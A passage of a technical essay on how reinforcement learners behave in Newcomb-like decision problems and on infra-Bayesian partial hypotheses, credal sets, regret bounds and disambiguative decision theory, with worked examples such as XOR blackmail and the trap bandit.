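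If the learner stops experimenting, its estimates need to be accurate only for the actions it keeps taking. Bell and colleagues show that a policy it settles on must still be *weakly ratifiable*, which means that all the actions the policy takes have the same value. A policy that always takes the same action meets this condition automatically, so a learner can settle on one box if it stops trying both boxes soon enough. It would then earn $10 a round because it hadn't found out that taking both boxes was worth $15.

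Sometimes even this doesn't help. In another of their examples, the agent loses 100 × (p − ½)² whichever of two actions it takes, where p is its probability of taking the first, and the first action also earns it 1. The best policy takes the first action 50.5% of the time and earns about 0.5 on average. But the first action is always worth 1 more than the second, so the only strongly ratifiable policy takes it every time and earns −24.

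### Learners that never settle

The theorem applies only if the learner's policy converges, which it may never do. In the old puzzle *Death in Damascus*, a man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo. Death has already decided to go to the city where he predicts the man will be, and if they meet, the man dies.

Bell and colleagues score survival as 10 and death as 0, and let Death choose each city with the same probability as the man. If the man goes to Damascus with probability d, Damascus is worth 10(1 − d) and Aleppo is worth 10d. The two are equal only at d = ½, which is the only strongly ratifiable policy and also the best one. It earns 5 on average, while always going to the same city earns 0.

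An ε-greedy learner can't settle on this policy. As it experiments less, it goes nearly every time to the city it currently rates higher. That city then becomes the more dangerous one, so the learner eventually switches, and the cycle repeats.

Softmax learners start out mixing evenly, so to test whether they would learn to mix in the right proportions, Bell and colleagues changed the payoffs so that meeting Death in Aleppo scored 5. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is then to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. They set the temperature in round n to n^(−α), where a larger α means faster cooling, and ran at least 20,000 trials of 5,000 rounds at each setting. They counted a trial as a success if the learner ended up valuing Aleppo at 5.5 or more. Aleppo is worth 6.67 under the best policy and 5 to someone who always goes there. The learner succeeded reliably if it cooled slowly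 enough, and its success rate changed abruptly at about α = 0.5.

Slow cooling isn't always enough. Bell and colleagues constructed the *Repellor Problem*, which has three actions arranged in a circle. The average reward for action i is

π(i + 1) + 4 × 13³ × π(i) × (π(1) − ¼)(π(2) − ¼)(π(3) − ¼),

where π(i) is the probability of action i and the second term counts only when all three probabilities are at least ¼. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each action a third of the time. But near that policy, the second term makes an action pay more the more often the learner takes it. If chance makes one estimate slightly too high, the learner takes that action more often, the action really does become better, and the learner moves further from an even mixture.

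They proved that a learner facing this problem almost surely never settles on any policy. The proof assumes that the learner keeps exploring, uses the same learning rate for all actions and becomes increasingly sensitive to small differences between its estimates, as a softmax learner does when its temperature falls towards zero.

Bell and colleagues' last example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move with the same probability as the learner. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, which averages −3, while always playing rock would draw every time and score 0. In five runs, an ε-greedy learner that experimented 1% of the time kept switching its favourite move, staying with each one for longer and longer. Bell and colleagues believe that even the proportions of its moves never settle, though they couldn't prove it.

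This learner is better off for failing to converge, because it has long runs of draws. Something similar can happen in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an ε-greedy learner experiments 1% of the time, uses the plain average of past rewards as its estimate for each action, and starts out in the habit of taking one box. Omega knows its current probabilities in every round. While the habit lasts, one box pays about $9.90 on average. Its first experiments with both boxes would typically go like this:

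| What it does | Reward | Average so far for both boxes | Habit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries both boxes | $15 | $15.00 | Both boxes |
| Takes both | $5 | $10.00 | Both boxes |
| Takes both | $5 | $8.33 | One box |
| Tries both again, about 100 rounds later | $15 | $10.00 | Both boxes |
| Takes both | $5 | $9.00 | One box |

The first time a learner in the habit of one-boxing takes both boxes, it gets $15 because Omega expected it to take one. Once taking both becomes a habit, Omega stops filling the second box and the average payoff falls. If the pattern continues, the learner takes both boxes in only about 2% of rounds and earns about $9.90 a round. A learner that starts out in the habit of taking both boxes gets about 10 cents on average when it tries one box, so it keeps taking both and earns $5.05 a round.

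None of this contradicts the theorem, since the first learner never stops switching. Bell and colleagues also prove that if the proportions of an ε-greedy learner's actions settle, each action it keeps taking for a fixed share of the time must earn the same amount when the learner always takes that action. In Newcomb's problem those amounts are $10 for one-boxing and $5 for two-boxing, so the learner can't settle into dividing its time between the two. But their results don't rule out a learner that takes one box in nearly every round.

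Kosoy's prediction can therefore come true even with this second kind of Omega, though partly because the learner keeps poor records. Its average for taking both boxes combines rounds played under two different habits, just as the player who lost her notes combined rounds played with different coins.

### Is reinforcement learning causal or evidential?

Kosoy wrote that, on a naive view, reinforcement learning looks like causal decision theory, because in its model the agent sets the actions, which cause later observations but have no causes themselves. Another commenter thought that learners without a model of the world end up with the evidential policy in most or all situations.

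Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, gives an argument for the second view. His learner follows what psychologists call the law of effect, which means it does whatever was followed by high rewards in similar past problems. He shows that a learner who does this over a series of Newcomb-like problems ends up following evidential decision theory. The proof is trivial, as he says, because the average reward that followed an action is an estimate of the expected reward given that action.

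Saying that learners repeat what has worked describes value learners well when Omega foresees their actions. When Omega knows only the probabilities of those actions, what has worked depends on whether the learner compares actions or policies. Taking both boxes has always worked better than taking one under a fixed policy, but one-boxing has worked better as a policy. Evidential and causal decision theorists could even agree about the actions under a fixed policy, because the box is full equally often whichever action is randomly selected. Bell and colleagues mention earlier research on learners that assign values directly to policies. Researchers usually show that such learners converge to the best policy considered.

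In her later comment, Kosoy considered keeping the traditional classification by calling reinforcement learning evidential. She then wondered what kind of learning agent would be a causal decision theorist. Such an agent would have to infer causes from its records, and the standard methods assume that it can intervene on variables from outside. If causes are physical, she argued, the agent can't treat its own choices as such interventions, because Omega has foreseen them.

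#### Who calculates the reward

Another complication arises if somebody else decides how much reward the agent gets. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent that tries to maximise a score from an overseer, where the score is the overseer's estimate of how much good the agent's action did. The overseer can calculate this estimate by conditioning on the action or by intervening on it, and the agent can calculate its expected score in either way too. The question is whether the overseer's decision theory or the agent's determines what the agent does.

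The answer depends on what the overseer sees. Take the original sums and an Omega that is right 90% of the time:

- If the overseer sees the money, she knows how well things went and no longer needs to infer it from the action. The score depends on the money, so a causal agent takes both boxes and an evidential agent takes one, whichever theory the overseer holds.
- If she sees only the action, she has to estimate the money. An evidential overseer scores one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000, so both kinds of agent take one box. A causal overseer scores two-boxing 1,000 higher than one-boxing, so both kinds take both.

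Oesterheld proves this in general using the fact that nobody can expect further evidence to move their estimate in a particular direction. The agent can therefore predict the overseer's average score even if she knows more than it does.

If a causal overseer sees only that the agent took both boxes, she will conclude that it probably got just $1,000. If she bases her scores on such estimates, she will teach the agent to take one box, which she thinks is the wrong choice. To teach it to take both, she has to give a higher score to the action she expects to have earned less.

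Oesterheld assumes that the agent already has a model of the world, and he leaves open which decision theory existing reinforcement learners follow. But his result makes it risky to infer from an agent's behaviour what kind of beliefs it has. An agent that reliably takes one box may be evidential, or it may be a causal agent whose overseer is evidential.

#### A causal agent that might be a simulation

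In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) try to get the best policy from causal decision theory by changing a different belief. If Omega makes its prediction by simulating the agent, the agent can't tell whether it is real or simulated. Suppose it gives each a probability of one half. If it is simulated, taking one box causes Omega to put $1,000,000 in the box, and if it is real, taking one box costs it $1,000. On average, taking one box is worth $499,500 more than taking both, so a causal decision theorist would take one box.

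Cooper and colleagues extend this to environments that respond to the agent's probabilities in more complicated ways, including some that contain no literal simulation. If the response changes smoothly with the agent's policy, some beliefs about which copy the agent might be make the best policy permissible under causal decision theory. If the response jumps, then in some cases no reasonable beliefs of this kind will always do so.

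They don't discuss how an agent would learn to believe that it might be the simulation. A value learner could hardly learn this from its rewards, because it never remembers having been the simulation, and in every round it remembers, taking both boxes paid more than taking one, given the policy it was following. The belief would have to come from its prior or from what it knows about how predictors work.

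### What a learner's choices tell us about its beliefs

If Omega foresees the agent's acts, the agent can learn to take one box using only two Q-values. It doesn't need a causal diagram, a joint distribution that includes its own choices, or a program that contains copies of the agent. This supports Kosoy's view that we should look at what an agent can learn before deciding what form its beliefs must take.

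Learning to one-box doesn't show that the learner believes its choice causes the money to be there. An attendant who filled the box after hearing the player's choice would produce the same Q-values, and the learner has no way to represent the difference. The learner's success also shouldn't persuade a causal decision theorist, who already knew that one-boxers get richer but denies that this makes one-boxing rational. They can say that the learner records its rewards accurately but draws the wrong conclusion about what to do.

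With the other kind of Omega, accurate beliefs aren't enough either. Once a learner settles on taking both boxes, it correctly values that action at $5 and taking one box at nothing. But it earns $5 a round less than the best policy, so its average regret never goes to zero. More data won't help, because a single number for each action can't express how the action's value varies with the policy.

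An agent that recorded its own probabilities, like the player with her three coins, could do better in the same environment. It would need to compare policies as an updateless agent does, using a belief that gives a value to each policy. Bell and colleagues mention recent methods for learning to predict rewards from policies, which could in principle avoid the failures they describe, though they weren't sure how practical these methods would be. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also cites their results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly.

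Three coins were enough for the player because the average reward rises linearly with p. In general there are far too many policies to try, even in small problems like the four-round bandit, whose policies had 85 entries each. The agent would have to assume that similar policies earn similar rewards, and follow each policy long enough for the predictor to respond to it.

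## Beliefs that describe only part of the environment

Kosoy argued that an environment containing Omega is always too complex to be one of the player's hypotheses. A rival as powerful as the player causes the same problem. In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each show heads or tails, and Alice wins if the coins match. Suppose each assumes that the other always shows the same side. Against such an opponent, Alice can win every round after the first by copying Bob's last coin, and Bob can do so by showing the opposite of Alice's. But when they use these rules against each other, neither always shows the same side, so each faces an opponent outside their hypotheses. If both start with heads, they repeat a cycle of four rounds in which each wins twice.

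The difficulty isn't peculiar to this game. As Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, explain, a strategy that learns to do well against every strategy in a class may not itself belong to the class. (Finding a natural class that contains its own learners is the *grain of truth problem*, which remains open.)

An agent could instead do without hypotheses about its environment and aim only to do nearly as well as the best strategy on a fixed list, which learning theorists call agnostic learning. Kosoy and Pathak consider this hopeless in bandit problems when the list is long, because regret grows with the square root of the number of strategies. Even the four-round bandit has 32,768 deterministic policies, and a ten-round version has more than 10³⁰⁷, if we count policies as the same when they differ only after histories they can't reach.

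### Hypotheses with gaps

Kosoy instead keeps the hypotheses but lets them be incomplete. A *partial hypothesis* constrains some features of the environment and leaves the rest open. On AXRP, she gave the example of a world made of an endless sequence of bits. One partial hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is zero. The odd-numbered bits can be anything, including a sequence that no computer could generate. An agent can hold this hypothesis even if a full description of the sequence would be far too complex for it.

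The interviewer asked why a Bayesian couldn't average over all the possibilities that the hypothesis allows. Kosoy replied that any such average also makes definite predictions about the odd bits. For example, a Bayesian who treats them as tosses of a fair coin must be almost certain that the next thousand odd bits will include between 450 and 550 ones. The partial hypothesis doesn't imply this. In Kosoy's view, Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", because they give a total probability of 1 to hypotheses simple enough for them to compute.

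*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives a more concrete example, a household robot. The robot can predict its own movements and the behaviour of objects fairly well with ordinary probabilities, but it can't do the same for the people around it, who may also respond to its earlier actions in ways that are hard to foresee. A partial hypothesis could include probabilities for the objects and set only loose limits on what the people do.

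We can state a partial hypothesis with a *credal set*, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means if the set contains two distributions, it also contains every weighted average of them, and "closed" means it includes its boundary. If there are two possible outcomes, a credal set is an interval, such as "the probability of a payout is between 0.3 and 0.7". An ordinary hypothesis is a credal set with one member.

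### The guaranteed value

When an agent can choose among actions, a partial hypothesis h gives a credal set h(a) for each action a. The expected reward from a could then be anywhere in a range, and the agent rates the action by the bottom of that range:

v_h(a) = min E_P[r(a, o)], taking the minimum over all P in h(a).

Here r(a, o) is the reward for taking action a and observing o. The *guaranteed value* of the hypothesis, V_h, is the rating of its best action:

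V_h = max v_h(a), taking the maximum over all actions a.

For example, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes a machine with two levers, or "arms", that pay $1 or nothing. The first lever's chance of paying is always between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's is always between 0.4 and 0.8. Within those limits, the chances can change every round, even in response to what the agent has done. The first lever is sure to average at least 30 cents per pull, and the second at least 40 cents. The guaranteed value is therefore 40 cents, which the agent gets by pulling the second lever.

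Kosoy treats this as a game against an adversary who picks a distribution from h(a) in every round. If h is true, the agent's regret over T rounds is

Regret = T × V_h − (the total reward the agent earns on average).

An agent that always pulls the second lever never has positive regret. If the adversary sets the first lever to 0.7 and the second to 0.4 for a thousand rounds, the agent earns about $400 when it could have earned $700, but its regret is zero. If the adversary instead sets the second lever to 0.8, the agent's regret is −$400.

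There is nothing to learn here, because the agent has only one hypothesis. Suppose it also considers a second one, with the two ranges swapped. Each hypothesis guarantees 40 cents, but on a different lever. The agent can start with the first lever, which has the guarantee under the second hypothesis. As long as that lever averages at least 40 cents, the agent has no regret under either hypothesis and doesn't need to know which is true. If the average falls clearly below 40 cents, the second hypothesis must be false, and the agent can switch levers.

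The adversary can still cost the agent money by setting the first lever just below 0.4, say at 0.395. After 10,000 rounds, the agent is $50 short on average, but luck moves its total by about $49 in either direction, so it can't yet tell that anything is wrong. Over a million rounds, luck moves the total by about $490, so the adversary can withhold about that much undetected. The hidden loss is proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so the loss per round shrinks from half a cent to a twentieth of a cent.

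### Blackmail by a predictor

In a problem called *XOR blackmail*, partial hypotheses lead an agent away from a mistake that its own records seem to support. Each year, there is a 1% chance that termites infest the agent's house and do $1,000,000 worth of damage. A predictor who knows whether there are termites, and whether the agent would pay, may send a letter demanding $1,000. It sends the letter if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the agent would pay on receiving the letter. ("XOR" is the logician's name for "exactly one of the two".)

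| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that always pays | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, pays $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Agent that never pays | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

Paying never prevents an infestation. It only changes which houses get letters, and it costs an average of $990 a year. But an evidential decision theorist who receives the letter pays, because she is certain that she has no termites if she pays and that she has them if she refuses. A causal decision theorist refuses, because nothing she does now affects the termites.

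Suppose the problem repeats every year and the agent learns from experience. In years when it receives a letter, it finds no termites if it pays and finds termites if it refuses. A value learner that keeps separate estimates for those years would value paying at −$1,000 and refusing at −$1,000,000, so it would learn to pay.

In the discussion under Finnveden's post, Kosoy explained how an agent with partial hypotheses could avoid this. She considered two hypotheses, both of which fit everything the agent will ever see:

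- *Fixed rate*: there is a 1% chance of termites each year, whatever the agent's policy. Letters may arrive in any pattern.
- *Paying prevents termites*: if the agent pays, there will be no termites. Letters may arrive in any pattern, and anything may happen when the agent doesn't pay.

The fixed rate of termites has to be the rate over all years, not the rate among years with letters, which is 100% for an agent that refuses. So the credal set for this hypothesis contains every joint distribution over letters and termites in which the chance of termites is 1%, however strongly the two are correlated.

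The hypotheses guarantee very different things:

| Hypothesis | Highest average cost of refusing | Highest average cost of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Paying prevents termites | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Under the fixed-rate hypothesis, refusing costs $10,000 on average regardless of when letters arrive, while paying could cost $11,000 if a letter came every year. Under the other hypothesis, the agent can't rely on paying, because it can pay only when a letter arrives. In the worst case, no letter ever comes and there are termites every year.

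An agent with low regret under both hypotheses must therefore refuse. Any policy meets the second hypothesis's guarantee of −$1,000,000, so that hypothesis doesn't affect what the agent ends up doing. The agent can meet the first hypothesis's guarantee of −$10,000 only by refusing, because paying leaves it $990 short every year. Kosoy's conclusion requires that the agent's prior include the fixed-rate hypothesis and that the class be learnable.

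A hypothesis that described more of what happens to an agent that pays still wouldn't justify paying. Suppose we add to "paying prevents termites" the true claim that letters reach an agent that always pays in 99% of years. Paying then has a guaranteed average cost of $10,990 a year. The agent might pay for a while on that basis, but the fixed-rate hypothesis still guarantees a lower cost for refusing. A true hypothesis can never guarantee more from a policy than the policy actually earns, because reality is one of the cases the hypothesis allows. A hypothesis on which paying cost only $1,000 a year would have to be false, and the agent would find this out in the first year it had termites and no letter.

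The agent does have to choose its policy before the letter arrives. Once it has the letter, the belief "paying prevents termites" guarantees that paying costs only $1,000, so the agent would again be tempted to pay.

An agent without partial hypotheses would also learn that refusing is cheaper if it kept an average for each policy instead of each action. But termites make its annual costs vary by about $100,000, so it would need tens of thousands of years under each policy to detect a difference of $990. On the fixed-rate hypothesis, the rate is the same under both policies, so the agent can subtract it out.

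### How quickly an agent can learn

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) gave a learning algorithm for bandits in which each lever has an unknown credal set. The agent knows a class of hypotheses about these sets. The sets obey constraints similar to those in ordinary linear bandits, where a lever's expected reward is a linear function of its features. Kosoy proved that the agent's regret over T rounds grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, so its average regret tends to zero whichever hypothesis is true.

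Her algorithm builds on a standard one for ordinary bandits. When rewards are between −1 and 1 and the game lasts N rounds, the standard algorithm rates a lever that it has pulled t times at

average reward so far + 2√(ln N / t),

and pulls the lever with the highest rating. In a game of 10,000 rounds, the added bonus is 0.61 after 100 pulls and 0.12 after 2,500. If a high rating is accurate, the agent has found a good lever, and if it is too high, pulling the lever will bring it down. With partial hypotheses, the agent is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but pessimistic about whatever that hypothesis leaves open.

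Kosoy also cites a theorem that for any policy, there is an ordinary bandit with K levers on which its regret is at least √(KT)/10. This is consistent with the $1.33 limit on regret in the earlier two-lever example, because the agent there knew that one lever was better by exactly 60 cents. When the levers can be arbitrarily close in value, no learner can avoid losses that grow with √T.

Appel and Kosoy extended the theory beyond bandits. In their framework, an "action" can be a whole policy for an episode, such as a game of chess, and an "observation" can be everything that happens in it. Their algorithm chooses actions that either earn high rewards or help to tell the hypotheses apart. With credal sets, one hypothesis can fit the behavior that another describes without the reverse being true. For example, the hypothesis that a lever pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 perfectly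 fits a lever that seems to pay exactly half the time, but the hypothesis "exactly 0.5" doesn't fit a lever whose probability of paying wanders between 0.3 and 0.7.

Their upper and lower limits on regret don't meet, but they are close enough to determine which classes allow regret over T episodes to grow like T raised to a power below 1. For episodes with a limited number of states and actions, they reduced the growth in regret from T^(2/3) to T^(1/2). Over a million episodes, that is a drop from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring other factors. They did not show that an agent could do the necessary calculations in a reasonable time.

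#### A learner that runs in polynomial time

Kosoy and Pathak addressed that question in October 2026. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. They found such an algorithm for one kind of bandit with partial hypotheses:

- An arm x and an outcome y are each a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point inside a ball. There are infinitely many arms.
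- The reward is a linear function of the arm and the outcome.
- Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations, Cy + Bx + d = 0, that the average outcome must satisfy. If there are too few equations to determine y, part of the outcome remains open. For example, a hypothesis might fix a shop's total sales at each price without fixing how they divide between morning and afternoon.
- The solutions to the equations must cut properly through the ball of outcomes instead of just grazing its surface.

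They prove that one polynomial-time policy has regret of at most about √T whichever hypothesis is true, up to factors logarithmic in T and polynomial in the other measures of the problem's size. No learner can do much better, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case.

The proof starts by joining an arm and its average outcome into a single list, (1, x, y). According to the true hypothesis, every list that can occur lies in a certain flat space, which the learner doesn't know. In the simpler version of the algorithm, the learner proceeds as follows:

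1. It keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) of lists that its experience supports.
2. For each arm, it finds the worst outcome inside the ellipsoid, and it picks the arm for which this is best. If some arm has no outcome inside the ellipsoid, it picks that arm to learn about it.
3. It plays the arm for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes.
4. If the average is outside the ellipsoid, it enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.

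The ellipsoid may omit bad outcomes that the learner hasn't seen, so the ratings in step 2 may be too high but not too low, apart from a small error due to chance. If the average outcome lies inside the ellipsoid, the arm's reward was at least its rating, so the learner has lost little. If the average lies outside, the learner may have lost a lot in that block, but the ellipsoid then grows by at least a fixed proportion, and such growth can happen only about log T times.

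With blocks of equal length, the regret is about T^(2/3). The improved version reduces it to √T by penalising outcomes far from the ellipsoid instead of ruling them out, and by ending a block as soon as the evidence against the current ellipsoid is strong enough. Kosoy and Pathak credit this improvement to the AI model GPT-6 Astra, which worked from their notes.

The learner may never identify the true hypothesis. If the adversary uses only some of the outcomes available to him, the learner won't discover the others, and it doesn't need to.

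#### Where the calculation becomes too hard

Kosoy and Pathak show that small changes to this setting make the problem *NP-hard*, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would also give one for thousands of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional counterpart) instead of a ball, if the arms form a shape with flat faces such as a cube, or if the coefficients of y in the equations can depend on the arm. In each case, even an agent that already knew the true hypothesis couldn't find the best arm quickly.

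They also give an example in which choosing is easy and only learning is hard. We can restate it with a group of 100 people. Each hypothesis is that a particular ten of them all know one another, which leaves open who else knows whom. Each arm is also a choice of ten people, and its reward is the fraction of pairs among them who know each other. Someone who knows the true hypothesis chooses the ten people it is about.

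Suppose that in every round the adversary shows the learner the complete list of who knows whom. After one round, the learner has all the information it needs. But to earn the full reward, it has to find ten people who all know one another, and there are about 17 trillion possible groups of ten. Finding such groups is NP-hard in general. So a class can be learnable in the sense of the regret bounds even though no practical agent could learn it.

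### Experiments with a worst-case agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes its agent as the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent. As a check, the researchers gave it a single ordinary hypothesis class that left nothing unspecified, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

They then tested it on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the other. The predictor reads the agent's policy with accuracy α. One-boxing earns 10α on average and two-boxing earns 11 − 10α, so one-boxing is better when α is above 55%. The agent switched from two-boxing to one-boxing at 55% and earned the highest possible reward both below and above that threshold.

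This doesn't test whether an agent can learn such a belief. The researchers gave the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and its beliefs never changed. They note that in this setting "there is nothing to be learned." Any agent that compared policies by expected reward would have done equally well with the same information. The value learners that get stuck on two-boxing, however, had only their rewards to learn from.

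In the *trap bandit*, the agent does learn. One lever pays $1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "safe" world, the levers do nothing else. In a "risky" world, the better-paying lever also has a small chance of costing $1,000 each time the agent pulls it. The reported figures imply that this chance is 1% and that each run lasts 100 rounds.

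The infra-Bayesian agent started with ordinary probabilities for which lever was better. It had no probability for whether the world was risky, and rated each lever by the worse of the two cases. The researchers compared it with Bayesian agents that did have such a probability:

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
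| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Regret in this table is the shortfall from the best policy for the actual world, not from a guaranteed value. Pulling the worse lever in a safe world costs 40 cents on average, so an agent with a regret of 39.6 pulled it in 99 rounds out of 100, while the Bayesian with the right expectations pulled it once.

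The comparison in mostly risky worlds depends on a very bad prior. The better-paying lever earns $9.60 less per pull than the other in a risky world and 40 cents more in a safe one. If we ignore what an agent might learn, that lever is worth avoiding whenever the chance of a risky world is above 4%. A Bayesian who put that chance at 10% would have been about as careful as the infra-Bayesian agent. The experiment shows that the worst-case rule protects an agent from being confidently wrong about a danger, but that this protection is expensive when the danger is rare.

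### Is the benchmark too weak?

An agent may have no regret only because its hypotheses guarantee so little. If its only hypothesis is "anything can happen", every policy has no regret. Kosoy and Pathak acknowledge that competing with the worst case of the true hypothesis is easier than competing with the best hypothesis in hindsight.

However, an agent with low regret across a whole class has to match the best guarantee that follows from *any* true hypothesis in it. Appel and Kosoy point out that such an agent will therefore take advantage of a favorable environment. In the example with two ranges, suppose we add the hypothesis that the first lever always pays 70% of the time. If that is true, the agent must eventually average about 70 cents, even though the hypothesis "between 0.3 and 0.7" is also true. The agent fails to exploit only the regularities that none of its hypotheses describes.

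An agent can't always meet the stricter benchmark, either. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems in which an agent's regret compared with the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. But with a modest number of levers, a standard algorithm can compete with the best lever in hindsight without any hypotheses, and partial hypotheses add little. They are useful when there are too many actions or policies to try one by one.

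Measuring regret in hindsight also revives the dispute about counterfactuals. Kosoy describes the usual benchmark as a comparison with what some fixed action would have earned in each round, given what the environment did in that round. Someone who one-boxes in every round of Newcomb's problem always finds a full box. With its contents held fixed, she would have earned $1,000 more each time by taking both, so she has a regret of $1,000 a round forever. This definition of regret builds in the causal decision theorist's argument. She has no regret relative to the guarantee "if I take one box, it will be full".

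### Is the worst case too gloomy?

Most environments aren't adversarial, so it seems odd to plan as if they were. Kosoy herself calls the approach "sort of pessimistic", since the agent imagines playing against an opponent whose gains are its losses. Suppose someone offers the agent a single bet that wins $1,000 or loses $1, and its only hypothesis is that the chance of winning is somewhere between 0 and 1. Most people would take the bet, but the agent declines because the worst case is a certain loss of $1.

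In a repeated problem, the agent can correct some of this by learning. If it also has hypotheses on which the bet usually wins, low regret requires it to try the bet and find out. But this doesn't help with a single choice, or in the trap bandit, where the agent can't learn whether the better lever is dangerous without pulling it. And with only the original ranges for the two levers, the agent would stay with the second lever even if the first had paid more for a thousand rounds. The researchers defend this as correct, since an adversary might be using those payments as a lure. That is a good reason if there may be an adversary, but otherwise the agent loses a lot of reward by staying with the second lever.

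### Is the hypothesis class a prior in disguise?

Somebody has to decide what a hypothesis leaves open. The experimenters told the agent with the two levers that the first pays at least 30% of the time, so the agent didn't learn this itself. They compared it with Bayesian agents that were certain of a particular pair of chances at a corner of the permitted range. They acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the whole range would also have pulled the second lever.

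In the trap bandit, this decision changes how the agent behaves. The researchers put "safe" and "risky" inside one hypothesis, so the agent guarded against both. If they had kept the facts about the levers the same but made "safe" and "risky" two hypotheses and required low regret under each, the agent would have had to risk the $1,000 loss to test whether the world was safe, because the safe hypothesis guarantees 70 cents a round instead of 30.

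So the charge is largely right. The class is an assumption that the agent brings to its experience, and realizability is still needed, since the guarantees apply only if at least one partial hypothesis is true. But this assumption is much weaker than the one a Bayesian needs. An agent can be right that termites strike 1% of houses without having any model of the blackmailer, whereas a Bayesian's hypothesis must also include probabilities for the letters, which may be wrong.

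The two kinds of error also differ in how an agent can detect them. The agent can discover that a hypothesis rules out something that happens, but no observation will contradict a hypothesis for leaving open something that never happens. In that case, the agent can only replace the hypothesis with a narrower one that guarantees more, if it has one, and see whether the guarantee holds.

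## A decision rule for partial beliefs, compared with the older theories

An agent that faces two levers with uncertain payouts can hold a separate credal set for each lever, so its beliefs already include what could happen if it pulled either one. At an agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon University in 2025, Kosoy presented a rule for agents whose beliefs aren't divided this way. Such an agent derives its counterfactuals from a single partial belief about everything that might happen, including what it will do. This belief leaves open which policy the agent will follow. To evaluate a policy, the agent removes only that ambiguity, so Kosoy calls the rule *disambiguative decision theory*.

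She also restated functional, causal and evidential decision theory in the same framework, which makes it easier to see what each theory needs and when they agree.

### How the rule works

An outcome, in this framework, is a complete record of what the agent sees, does and receives. Each outcome x has a loss L(x), which is zero or more. An outcome is *consistent* with a policy if every action in it is the one the policy prescribes. Write C_π for the set of outcomes consistent with policy π, and Θ for the agent's belief, which for now we can treat as a credal set. The agent chooses the π with the lowest value of

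max Σₓ θ(x) × L(x), adding over the outcomes x in C_π and taking the maximum over all θ in Θ.

The worst case is a maximum here because the agent is counting losses instead of rewards.

Take Newcomb's problem with the original sums and an Omega that is right 99% of the time. Let the loss be the shortfall from $1,001,000, the most that anyone can get. The player's belief contains two distributions and all their weighted averages. In the first distribution, she takes one box and it is 99% likely to be full. In the second, she takes both and the first box is 1% likely to be full. To evaluate one-boxing, she strikes out every outcome in which she takes both boxes and adds up the losses that remain. She evaluates two-boxing in the same way:

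| Policy | Loss in the first distribution | Loss in the second distribution | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000 | $0 | $11,000 |
| Take both boxes | $0 | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 | $990,000 |

She takes one box. The zeros appear because an outcome that contradicts the policy counts as zero loss. An adversary who wants her to lose as much as possible therefore avoids putting probability on such outcomes. Earlier versions of infra-Bayesianism achieved this with an imaginary state of maximum reward, called "Nirvana", which the agent enters if it contradicts a prediction about itself.

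An evidential decision theorist would now rescale the probabilities that remain. Kosoy's agent doesn't, so it never has to divide by zero. But this works only because the belief is partial. Suppose the player instead had a single distribution that made her 99% likely to take one box. One-boxing would then have an expected loss of 0.99 × $11,000 = $10,890, and two-boxing would have an expected loss of 0.01 × $990,000 = $9,900. She would take both boxes because she didn't expect to. Taking the worst case over every policy she might follow prevents this.

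Striking out outcomes leaves probabilities that add up to less than 1. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, which applies the same rule to a series of problems with predictors, calls such a set of weights a *contribution* and interprets the missing probability as the probability of a logical contradiction. In the full theory, a belief is a *supracontribution*, a closed convex set of contributions that includes the one with all weights zero. If it includes a contribution, it also includes every smaller one. The smaller ones never affect the worst case, since lower weights can't produce a higher loss.

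A reader of that post pointed out that contributions correspond to the weighted probabilities Joe Halpern has studied, and asked whether the rule was the same as one Halpern and Leung had proposed. The reply was that Halpern and Leung's rule minimises weighted regret, whereas this one minimises weighted loss, and that minimising worst-case regret doesn't combine well with learning.

### What the older theories need

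In Kosoy's framework, functional decision theory uses a belief of the same form as the updateless agent's map. The belief assigns each policy π a distribution ν_π, which can give probability only to outcomes consistent with π. The agent picks the policy π with the lowest expected loss under ν_π.

We can translate a problem in this form into a partial belief without more information, by taking the smallest supracontribution that contains every ν_π. We got the player's belief about Newcomb's problem this way. The translation discards the labels that match each distribution to its policy, so Kosoy's agent has to make up for them by checking which outcomes are consistent with each policy.

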